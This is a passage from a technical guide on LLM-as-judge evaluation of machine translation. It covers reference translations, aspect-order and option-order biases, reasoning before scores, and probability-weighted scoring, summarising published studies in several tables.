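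These results are not enough reason for developers to leave out the source. The models tested are several generations old, and Cui (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Scorers*, notes that another 2024 study found the opposite effect of including it. Gain and colleagues also point out that a high average can hide failures in the cases where the source matters, such as an ambiguous pronoun or a faulty reference. Without the source, a judge could not tell that "The dog stayed inside" is a bad reference.

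Adding a reference to a prompt that already contained the source raised accuracy by about 15 points for Llama 2 7B and by 3.6 points for Llama 2 70B. It did not raise accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it did improve that model's judgments of single segments for English–German and Chinese–English, but not for English–Russian.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer judges. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected sentences containing culture-specific terms from classic novels such as *Don Quixote* and *Anna Karenina*. GPT-5-nano scored translations of these sentences on five aspects, with and without a published human translation as the reference. The researchers measured its agreement with human rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of translations that the judge and human rank the same way minus the share they rank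 in opposite ways.

| Aspect | Without reference | With reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Functional equivalence | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Contextual accuracy | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Naturalness | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

Yuan and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which seems generous. Leaving ties aside, a gain of 0.03 means the judge orders about 1.5 more pairs per hundred correctly. Still, the reference helped on all five aspects, most with fidelity (keeping the literal meaning) and least with naturalness, which a reader can mostly judge from the candidate alone. We would expect this pattern if the reference mainly supplies meaning.

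Merx and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding a reference translation to the prompt. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored translations from English into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. It was given the source, the candidate translation, and an instruction describing the audience and purpose. One native speaker of each language rated 160 translations. Without a reference, the Pearson correlation between the judge's translation ratings and the native speaker's ranged from 0.73 for Khmer to 0.87 for French and Indonesian. Adding a reference sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the correlation and Krippendorff's alpha, always by less than 0.07.

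This test has so few ratings per language that it could easily miss a gain as small as the one on novels. Its results still make a large gain unlikely, at least for everyday text and a judge this strong. Including Khmer and Javanese is useful because people often assume that references are essential for languages with less training data.

### When a metric with a reference beats a judge without one

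When a simple reference-based metric beats a reference-free judge, this shows that the reference contains useful information, but not that adding it to the prompt will improve the judge's evaluations. The result is therefore not enough to conclude, as developers sometimes do, that the judge needs a reference too.

Huang and colleagues tested chrF, a metric that counts the character sequences a candidate shares with the reference. It ranked 73.4% of system pairs correctly, far ahead of Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B when those judges had only the source and candidate. Given the same references as chrF, the 7B model overtook it with 74.8%, but the 13B model reached only 65.0%.

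COMET-22, a trained metric that uses references, also beat every judge in that study on single segments. But it was trained on many human ratings, so its advantage can't be due to the reference alone.

In the audience-and-intent study, by contrast, chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, had a reference but reached correlations of only 0.35 to 0.51, far below the judge, which had none. The same caution applies to the WMT 2025 tests, where chrF did better than COMET and MetricX on the harder test sets. Finding out whether a judge benefits from a reference requires running the same judge on the same translations with and without one.

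### When the reference is faulty

Huang and colleagues also tested flawed references. They selected 343 Chinese–English source texts whose human reference had an MQM penalty of at least 2, which could mean as little as two minor errors. On these texts, giving GPT-3.5 the reference as well as the source lowered its system-level accuracy from 89.0% to 78.9%, while Llama 2 70B's stayed at 80.2%. GPT-3.5's agreement on single segments still rose a little, from a Kendall's tau of 0.142 to 0.187. Because the test covered only one language pair, it is better evidence that flawed references make the benefit unreliable than that they always do harm.

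A stricter test is to swap in a completely wrong reference. Gain and colleagues did this with trained metrics, taking 6,902 good translations and replacing either the source or the reference with text from an unrelated example. A metric that judges accuracy by the source should react more strongly to the wrong source, but COMET reacted more strongly to the wrong reference. Its average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source and to 0.45 with the wrong reference. MetricX was more balanced. Overall, the wrong reference worsened its scores about a third more than the wrong source did, and for translations out of English the two had about the same effect.

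Prompted judges might behave differently, and two papers on other tasks have conflicting results. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) had judges check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left everything else unchanged. On two of the three benchmarks, this made all four judges accept correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers to factual questions, and those judges tended to ignore the new reference when it contradicted their prior knowledge.

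A likely explanation is that a judge follows the reference when it has no firm answer of its own. It may have memorized the answer to a factual question, but it has to work out the right value for a software tool from the details of the case. If the same is true of translation, a wrong reference would do the most damage in languages the judge handles poorly. References also help most in those languages, so checking their quality matters most there.

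A reference can also be accurate but written in the wrong tone. Merx and colleagues noted that some of their references were rather formal. When they told their 27-billion-parameter translation model about the audience, the judge's ratings rose on average, but chrF++ fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points, depending on the language. Part of this disagreement probably arose because formal references penalize good informal translations. But the judge, unlike chrF++, could also read the instruction. When the researchers hid it from the judge, its ratings for French and Khmer also fell. The study therefore shows that knowing the purpose affects the judge's ratings, but gives weaker evidence that formal references caused the disagreement.

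### References that the model writes itself

Cui tested generated references without showing them to a judge. A language model translated each source into English, and a separate program scored the candidate by how similar in meaning it was to that translation.

Cui compared this method with asking the same model for a score, using four models and translations from Nepali, Estonian, Sinhala, Romanian and Russian. The generated reference gave a higher Pearson correlation with human ratings in 13 of the 20 comparisons. (A fifth model also did better, but its baseline came from a different, older model.) All four models improved on Romanian and Russian. Six of the seven losses were on Estonian or Sinhala, which is consistent with the concern that a model that handles the source language poorly writes a poor reference.

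A second experiment compared the method with trained reference-free metrics on four language pairs. Cui reports that the method did better on three, but every correlation was below 0.05, including those of the trained metrics. None of the scores was a useful measure of quality, so their ranking hardly matters.

These results don't show what would happen if a judge wrote a translation, read it, and then scored the candidate. This might avoid some of the problems of a similarity score, since the judge could still recognize a good candidate that differs from its own translation. It could also make the judge favor candidates that resemble its own writing.

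### When a reference is worth its cost

For everyday text in a language that a strong current judge handles well, a developer should start without a reference, because the measured benefit is too small to justify paying a translator. For literary or culture-heavy text, a good reference is worth including if one already exists, and perhaps worth buying if small differences between systems matter.

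It is less clear that references help with languages the judge handles poorly. The results for Khmer and Javanese were not encouraging, although in principle such languages should benefit most. It makes sense to buy references for a small sample first, have people rate candidate translations of the same texts, and run the judge with and without the references. If the references don't improve the judge's agreement with the human ratings, there is no reason to buy the rest.

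Whether a reference is practical also depends on the intended use. A team comparing ten systems on a fixed test set needs only one reference per source, and can reuse it for every future system. A company that translates new customer messages every day would need a new human translation of each one, which would make the machine translation unnecessary.

The quality of reference translations matters more than their number. A professional should write the reference for the same audience as the candidate translations, and a second person should check it against the source. If a translation's quality is unknown, it is better to leave it out of the prompt.

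The wording of the prompt may also help. GEMBA's templates ask the judge to score "with respect to the human reference," which invites it to treat the reference as the standard. A more careful version of the line in the dog prompt would be:

```
English reference translation (one possible version, which may
contain errors): The dog ran outside.

Judge accuracy against the German source. Do not lower a score
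just because the wording differs from the reference.
```

Gain and colleagues suggest going further by having the judge assess accuracy from the source before it sees the reference. They present this as an idea to test, and the wording above needs testing too. An easy first test is to give the judge a few correct translations with deliberately wrong references and see whether the translations' scores drop.

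## Scoring several aspects in a fixed order

The dog prompt asks for accuracy, fluency, terminology and style in that order, and a judge might answer "1, 5, 5, 5". The numbers have no labels, so a program can match them to the aspects only if the order never changes. A fixed order also means that every candidate is scored the same way. If a developer scored accuracy first for one system and fluency first for another, part of the difference between their scores could come from the order.

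Published translation prompts work the same way. One in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) has the judge list the errors, then score accuracy from 0 to 100, then score fluency "regardless of accuracy". That phrase is presumably there to keep the first score from influencing the second, but an instruction may not be enough to prevent it. (The order here is only a sequence. Some prompts also rank the aspects by importance, which the section on comparing two candidates covers.)

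### How one score affects the next

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. For three scores s1, s2 and s3, and a prompt x, the probability of the whole answer is

p(s1, s2, s3 | x) = p(s1 | x) · p(s2 | s1, x) · p(s3 | s1, s2, x)

The first score depends on the prompt alone, the second also depends on the first, and the third depends on both.

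Suppose a judge scores "The dog stayed inside" only on accuracy and fluency, and always writes the most likely score. In this simplified example, accuracy can only be 1 or 3 and fluency 3 or 5. The probabilities are invented.

| Order | First score | Second score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | Accuracy: 1 (80%) or 3 (20%) | Fluency after a 1: 3 (60%) or 5 (40%) | Accuracy 1, fluency 3 |
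| Fluency first | Fluency: 5 (90%) or 3 (10%) | Accuracy after a 5: 3 (55%) or 1 (45%) | Accuracy 3, fluency 5 |

The right scores are 1 for accuracy and 5 for fluency. In either order, the model scores the first aspect correctly and scores the second too close to the first. The two scores average 2 when accuracy comes first and 4 when fluency comes first.

The order matters because this judge is inconsistent, not because of the formula alone. A fully consistent judge would have the same overall chance of giving a 5 for fluency in either order. If this judge gave a 5 for fluency 90% of the time after an accuracy score of 3, its overall chance of a 5 would be 50% with accuracy first (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 90% with fluency first. Averaging many runs of one order at a higher temperature would therefore not fix the problem.

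### Order effects, halo effects and real correlation

Aspect scores can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to order, one of which is that the qualities themselves are correlated. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* finds a correlation of 0.39 between accuracy and fluency across the whole corpus of WMT's human MQM ratings. For English–Korean, *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.29 between human accuracy and fluency scores, 0.10 between accuracy and style, and 0.01 between fluency and style. The 0.29 is probably a little high, because untranslated text counted as both an accuracy error and a fluency error.

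Another reason is a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of a text influences the score for every aspect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, defines it as correlation among a rater's scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain. When LLM judges and trained human raters scored the same essays on the same traits, no judge showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. A judge can show a halo effect whatever order it scores the aspects in, even if it scores each one in a separate call.

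An order effect is a change in a score when only the order of the aspects changes, so a high correlation between aspects is not enough to prove one. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score four qualities of news summaries in a single answer. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. They call this an anchoring effect, where the later score stays too close to the earlier one, but a strong halo effect could produce the same correlation.

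Their other test is more direct, though it used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kendall's tau between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when the model scored coherence first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it scored coherence second, third and fourth. Scoring coherence later seems to have made the scores slightly less accurate.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, adjusts a judge's scores for chat answers to remove correlation caused by differences in prompt difficulty and model quality. The scores for the four aspects still correlated strongly, and the report concludes that scoring only one aspect is a safe simplification. That may be fine for ranking chat answers, but some of the remaining correlation could be a halo effect, in which case the judge did not measure the four aspects separately.

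Agreement with human raters on each aspect can hide this problem. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) points out that a judge of language learners' essays can rank the learners well on every aspect and still miss each learner's strengths and weaknesses. A translation judge that gave every candidate the same number for accuracy and fluency might still agree fairly well with human raters on both, because the two are usually correlated across a corpus.

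### What happens when the aspects change places

The most direct evidence on aspect order comes from Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They tested six open models from three families on two sets of English texts with human ratings. One set had 96 stories by human writers, scored on coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, relevance and complexity. The other had 400 summaries of news articles, scored on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

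Their prompt closely resembles the dog prompt. It includes a short description of each aspect, and the judge must evaluate the aspects in the order listed, giving each a whole number from 1 to 5 with no explanation. The main difference is that the judge writes the aspect's name beside each score, which makes it easy to match scores to aspects when the order changes.

The researchers used *balanced* orders, which put every aspect in every position equally often. For four aspects, they used eight orders. Four of these each start with a different aspect and go through the list in sequence, returning to the top after the last aspect. The other four do the same backwards. For the six story aspects, they used twelve orders.

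For each judge and aspect, Xu and colleagues tested whether the score depended on the aspect's place in the list. It did in 58 of 60 tests, including all 24 on summaries. This table shows how far an aspect's average score moved between its best and worst places:

| Judge | Stories, average aspect | Stories, most affected aspect | Summaries, average aspect | Summaries, most affected aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
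| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The largest shift, 0.80, is a fifth of the distance from 1 to 5. The shifts are averages over the whole set of texts, so they are large enough to matter when two systems differ by a few tenths of a point. The pattern varied from model to model, and no position is best for a given aspect. Qwen3.5-9B scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when engagement came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

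The experiment changed the order of the aspects in the prompt and the order of the scores in the answer together, so it can't separate the effect of reading the aspects in a different order from that of writing the scores in a different order. In practice, someone choosing a prompt always changes both together anyway.

Xu and colleagues then compared three methods that used the same number of calls: repeating one fixed order, using random orders, and using the balanced set. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human scores.

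| Judge | Stories, fixed | Stories, random | Stories, balanced | Summaries, fixed | Summaries, random | Summaries, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.201 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.300 | 0.335 | 0.323 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.423 | 0.428 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.330 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.451 |
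| Gemma-3-12B | 0.338 | 0.393 | 0.381 | 0.455 | 0.481 | 0.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.347 | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.507 |

Balanced orders did better than the fixed order in all twelve comparisons, but most gains were small and only six were statistically significant. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Part of the gain may come from averaging itself. A judge at temperature 0 gives nearly the same whole-number scores each time it receives the same prompt, while an average over different orders can fall between whole numbers and separate texts that would otherwise tie.

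None of these texts were translations, and there seems to be no published test of aspect order on translations. In one of the closest studies, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open models score adequacy, fluency and terminology in one answer, along with an overall score. They compared nine prompting strategies across 27 languages and several tasks, but didn't vary the aspect order.

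Their results suggest that a finding about one judge may not apply to another. Writing the instructions in the candidate's language raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts. Translation judges are probably subject to order effects too, since they write their scores in the same way, but the size of the effect is unknown. It is also unknown for the strongest closed models, which Xu and colleagues didn't test.

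### The order of the score options

The dog prompt contains a second list, which describes the scores from "1 = very poor" to "5 = excellent". Choosing from this list is like answering a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favor an option because of its position. Xu and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with the same six models. This time the judge scored one aspect at a time, from a list describing each score, and wrote feedback before giving the number.

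They used ten orders of the five options, so that each score stood in each position twice. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the texts were. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last options:

| Judge | Stories, first | Stories, last | Summaries, first | Summaries, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
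| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option and Gemma-3-27B strongly favored the last. The dog prompt lists the options from worst to best, so the first judge would tend to give low scores and the second high ones. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing the options from best to worst, but that can't be the right fix for every judge, because their biases run in opposite directions. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no option-order bias, yet its scores moved by up to 0.54 points when the order of the aspects changed, so judges should be tested for both biases.

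#### The size of the list

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine options. They measured the bias with *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when a judge chooses every position equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same one:

V = √( χ² / (N(n − 1)) )

Here N is the number of judgments, n is the number of options, and χ² measures how far the choices depart from an even split. For five of the six judges, V was lowest with three or five options. Gemma-3-27B, the most biased judge on average, had a V of 0.172 with two options, 0.066 with three, 0.114 with five and 0.220 with nine. Reducing the scale to a yes-or-no question therefore doesn't avoid the bias.

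#### Remedies that mostly failed

The researchers also tried changing the prompt. These figures compare the strength of the position preference with that under the ordinary prompt, averaged over the six judges and both sets of texts:

| Change to the prompt | Position preference |
|---|---|
| Describe the scores in running prose instead of a list | 21% stronger |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order of the options | 1% weaker |
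| Have the judge score again after seeing its earlier score | 6% weaker |
| Ask for a step-by-step check | 8% weaker |
| Add two worked examples, one for each end of the scale | 34% weaker |

Only the worked examples made much difference, but a significant bias remained in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and texts. Changing the temperature had no real effect. More reasoning helped unevenly. For GPT-OSS-20B on stories, the χ² measure of bias fell from 151 to 43 when the reasoning effort went from low to medium, then rose to 58 at high.

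#### How many orders are enough

Averaging over several option orders worked better than any change of wording. In 8 of 12 comparisons, averaging over ten balanced orders agreed with human scores clearly better than repeating one fixed order ten times. The largest gain was 0.083 in Pearson correlation. Three orders captured 70% of the total gain and five captured 87%, while repeating the same order ten times captured only 8%. Random orders again did about as well as balanced ones, so a developer can shuffle the options a few times.

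#### Which candidate comes first

Xu and colleagues also report that using balanced orders instead of a fixed order changed which of four candidates ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. A sentence in their discussion seems to attribute this to aspect order, but the figure comes from the option-order experiment. It is based on three datasets, two of which contain chat answers with a single overall score and so have no aspects to reorder.

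Some of the 15% to 41% also comes from ties rather than bias. With four candidates and whole-number scores from 1 to 5, two candidates often tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders breaks many of these ties, and the new winner can differ from the old one even if the judge has no preference for any position. This could help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no option-order bias, still changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts.

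### One order, several orders or separate calls

Suppose a developer wants scores on four aspects for 1,000 translations. These are the main choices:

| Design | Calls | Effect on aspect-order bias |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1,000 | Leaves it in place |
| Three random orders, averaged | 3,000 | Should reduce it |
| Eight balanced orders, averaged | 8,000 | Gives every aspect an equal share of each place |
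| One call per aspect | 4,000 | Removes it, because each answer has only one score |

The finding that three orders give most of the gain applies to score options; for aspects, Xu and colleagues tested only the full sets of eight or twelve orders. Three is still a sensible starting number, and each call can shuffle both the aspects and the score options without adding calls. The prompt should then require the aspect's name beside each score, because a bare "1, 5, 5, 5" is easy to match to the wrong aspects.

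Scoring each aspect in a separate call seems the cleanest solution, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by default to avoid halo effects. Separate calls also let the developer choose what the judge reads for each aspect. In *Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2024), the judge scores fluency from the translation alone. If *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* ("The dog ran outside") is translated as "The dog stayed inside", a judge that hasn't seen the German can't lower the fluency score because of the wrong meaning.

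The evidence that separate calls improve scores is mixed, though. Sunkavalli tested them on six inexpensive models grading Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. The halo effect, measured as leftover correlation between the scores, fell for five of the six models, and its typical value fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The scores therefore became more distinct, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate.

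*M-MAD* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from translation. Its system uses separate prompts to find errors of accuracy, fluency, style and terminology, then has copies of the model debate each set of findings. On Chinese–English with GPT-4o mini, merging the four aspects into one prompt lowered the segment-level Pearson correlation from 0.577 to 0.432. Some of this large drop may have come from the debates, which had a less focused list of errors to work with. Popov and colleagues found the opposite with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, when they split its search for errors into two passes. Both studies prompted models for errors instead of scores, and neither varied the aspect order.

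Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found no benefit from judging each aspect in a separate call. Twelve judges compared pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The study measured their F1 score for predicting whether a person preferred the first answer, the second or neither. When the judges gave only verdicts, separate calls lowered F1 by an average of only 0.2 points. When they also had to explain each verdict, separate calls lowered F1 by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse. The explanations were twice as long in separate calls and agreed with the human preferences less often.

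Using a separate call for each aspect also doesn't guarantee that a judge will tell the aspects apart. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), judges compared two answers to a question about an image, one criterion per call. For some open-ended questions, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. In about a third of these cases, GPT-4o chose the same answer on all the conflicting criteria.

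A developer who scores all the aspects in one call should keep the list short. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the scores an answer gets when all criteria share one call with those it gets when each criterion has its own. For Qwen3-32B on scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference was 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Even with three criteria, all three scores matched for just 41% of answers on a set of general instructions.

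Judging criteria together can change a score without making it less accurate. On medical conversations, the paper also measured agreement with GPT-4.1, a stronger judge. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when judging all the criteria together (77.3% against 72.9%), while Qwen3-32B agreed slightly less often (81.5% against 83.0%). The paper accepts that related criteria can sometimes provide useful context. In translation, for example, looking for terminology errors might help a judge notice that a word has the wrong meaning.

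### When a fixed order is good enough

Scoring aspects in a fixed order at temperature 0 gives nearly the same scores each time, which is useful for tracking a system over months. But repeatable scores can still be biased. In the rubric interference study, the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when given the same prompt again, but their verdicts changed when the order or the set of criteria did.

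The bias distorts a comparison between two systems only if it affects them unequally. Suppose system A deserves an average fluency score of 3.5 and system B deserves 4.0. If scoring fluency second lowers every fluency score by 0.3, A gets 3.2 and B gets 3.7. Both scores are wrong, but B still leads by the correct margin of 0.5.

The bias from a fixed order doesn't cancel out when comparing two systems if each fluency score shifts toward the accuracy score before it. Suppose it moves a quarter of the way. If system A scores 4.5 for accuracy and system B scores 3.0, A's fluency score rises from 3.5 to 3.75 and B's falls from 4.0 to 3.75. B's advantage in fluency disappears, and rerunning the same prompt would give the same wrong result. This is most likely to cause trouble when one system is accurate but stiff and the other is fluent but careless, which is also when separate aspect scores would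 be most useful.

Even a constant bias matters if the developer compares one aspect with another, releases every translation that scores above a threshold, or compares new scores with old ones from a prompt that listed the aspects in different positions. For example, adding an aspect at the top of the list moves all the others down one place, so the developer should rescore some old translations before treating the two sets of scores as comparable.

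A simple check is to score a sample twice, once in the usual order and once in reverse. If the score gaps between systems barely change, one fixed order is probably good enough for comparing them. If the gaps do change, it is worth using several orders, or a separate call for each aspect if a sample of human ratings shows that separate calls help. Reversing a list of four aspects moves the middle two by only one place, so a developer who cares about those would also need to test orders that put each of them first.

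## Numeric-only answers and the choice of scale

The dog prompt asks for four numbers "and nothing else." It could also ask for a reason, either after each number or before it. For the accuracy of "The dog stayed inside," the three kinds of answer might look like this:

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Number only | 1 |
| Number, then reason | 1. The dog ran out, but the translation keeps it inside. |
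| Reason, then number | The dog ran out, but the translation keeps it inside. 1 |

The last two answers use the same words, but the reason can affect the score only if it comes first, because each part of an answer depends on what the judge has already written. The same applies when the judge gives several aspect scores in a row.

If the judge writes a 5 and its explanation then shows that the dog is in the wrong place, a program that reads the scores will still record the 5. The explanation may also simply justify the 5, so an explanation written after the score is poor evidence of how the judge produced it.

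### Reasons before and after the number

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four GPT models rate 25 sets of model-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). Every set had faults such as repetition or contradiction. These are the average scores from three of the judges, using one wording of the request:

| Judge | Number only | Number, then reason | Reason, then number |
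|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Largely as expected, the June version of GPT-4 gave similar scores when it added a reason after the number, and much harsher ones when it gave the reason first. The other two judges changed their scores even when the reason came second. This is possible because a judge reads the whole request before it writes anything, and this request included the instruction to "point out the issues."

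Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so their study can't show which format was more accurate. Chiang and Lee (2023) made that comparison in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* and found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently correlated better with human ratings when it was asked to explain them. Later results are less favorable to explanations.

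### Reasoning models as translation judges

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, even when the prompt asks for only a number, and the developer still pays for that reasoning.

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, tested four open reasoning models on WMT 2024 translations in three language pairs, using the error-listing GEMBA-MQM prompt. The reasoning models that had ordinary counterparts did worse than them in nearly half of the comparisons. The models generally did no more reasoning on difficult segments than on easy ones. They also reported errors in translations that human annotators had marked as error-free.

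Zhan and colleagues then trained three of the models to reason in a short, fixed sequence, marking the errors, labeling their severity and then calculating the score. The 11,960 training examples came from human MQM annotations. The training cut the amount of reasoning about 35-fold. Average agreement with human ratings rose from 68.3 to 72.2 for QwQ 32B, the largest of the three, and from 61.1 to 69.8 for the smallest. QwQ's time for 1,000 English–German segments fell from 12 minutes to 40 seconds.

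The training also taught the models what human annotators mark, so shorter reasoning alone can't explain the result. But the models didn't need long reasoning to reach this level of agreement. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may use their reasoning better. A developer can test a newer model by running the same prompt at two levels of reasoning effort.

### What a single printed number hides

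A language model writes in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Before it writes a score, it gives every possible token a probability. At temperature 0 it prints only the most likely token, and the probabilities are lost.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed two problems with printed scores. One number often dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly asked for decimals. Both cause ties, like GEMBA's many scores of exactly 95. Their solution was to multiply each possible score k by its probability p(k) and add up the results:

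weighted score = Σ k · p(k)

Here is an invented example, in which a judge scores the accuracy of three translations of *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* ("The dog ran outside"):

| Candidate | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog raced outside | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| The dog walked outside | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.50 |
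| The dog got out | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45 | 5 | 3.50 |

The first candidate's weighted score is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.35. The first two candidates tie on the printed score, but the first has a much higher weighted score.

The third candidate gets the highest printed score, although the judge gives it a 40% chance of a 2. ("The dog got out" can also mean that it escaped.) The weighted score doesn't show this split either, since it is the same for the second and third candidates. The second candidate's probabilities cluster around 3 and 4 (standard deviation 0.74), while the third's are split between 2 and 5 (standard deviation 1.40). A developer who saves the probabilities can send cases like the third to a person.

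#### Whether weighting helps

On news summaries, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation (Pearson's correlation computed on ranks) between G-Eval's scores and human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5, and from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. Kendall's tau for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues say the drop occurred because the many ties among the unweighted scores had inflated the earlier figure.

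Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared weighted scores with printed scores on chat answers. Four judges scored pairs of answers, earning full credit when the answer labeled as better got the higher score and half credit for a tie. Across all judges, datasets and prompts, the weighted score beat the printed one in 92 of 120 comparisons.

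Widening the scale did not remove the need to weight scores by their probabilities. Moving from a 1-to-9 scale to a 1-to-99 scale raised the share of pairs with tied printed scores from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and lowered it from 35% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the pairs that tied on the 9-point scale, the weighted score was right about 70% of the time with either judge, so the probabilities contained information that the printed scores did not.

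The same study compared answers with and without a brief explanation before the score. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, the larger of its two datasets, when the judge scored each answer separately:

| Judge | Printed, reason first | Printed, number only | Weighted, reason first | Weighted, number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
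| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Every judge did best when asked for only a number, with the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Once a judge has written an explanation, that explanation largely determines the score, and the probabilities cluster around one number. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation was more than twice as large without the explanation. The small models gained a lot from leaving the explanation out, but GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, so the choice may matter little for a strong judge.

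#### When token probabilities are unavailable

Some providers don't let users see token probabilities. GPT-4's were unavailable when Liu, Iter and colleagues ran their tests, so they requested each score 20 times at temperature 1 and used how often each number appeared as its probability. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses 20 samples at temperature 1.

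Twenty samples give a rough estimate. In the example above, the typical error in the average for "The dog walked outside" would be 0.74/√20, or about 0.17 points. That is small enough to distinguish it from a candidate at 4.35, but not from one at 3.6. The temperature has to be above 0 for the samples to differ.

Sampling is also better for a reasoning model, since the token probabilities after one chain of reasoning reflect only that chain. A developer who draws several samples should shuffle the score options between them.

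Token probabilities are easiest to use with single-digit scores. Many models write 95 as two tokens, so a program has to combine the probabilities of both. In an answer with several scores, the earlier scores also affect the probabilities of the later ones.

### One judgment on thirteen scales

A score of 4 out of 5 and a score of 80 out of 100 should mean the same thing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested whether they do. GPT-5-mini wrote answers to 2,284 questions from six benchmarks covering math, science, programming, instruction following and open-ended requests. It then judged its own answers on thirteen ranges, with everything else in the prompt unchanged. The prompt asked for a single number and no explanation. The researchers converted each score to a scale of 0 to 100:

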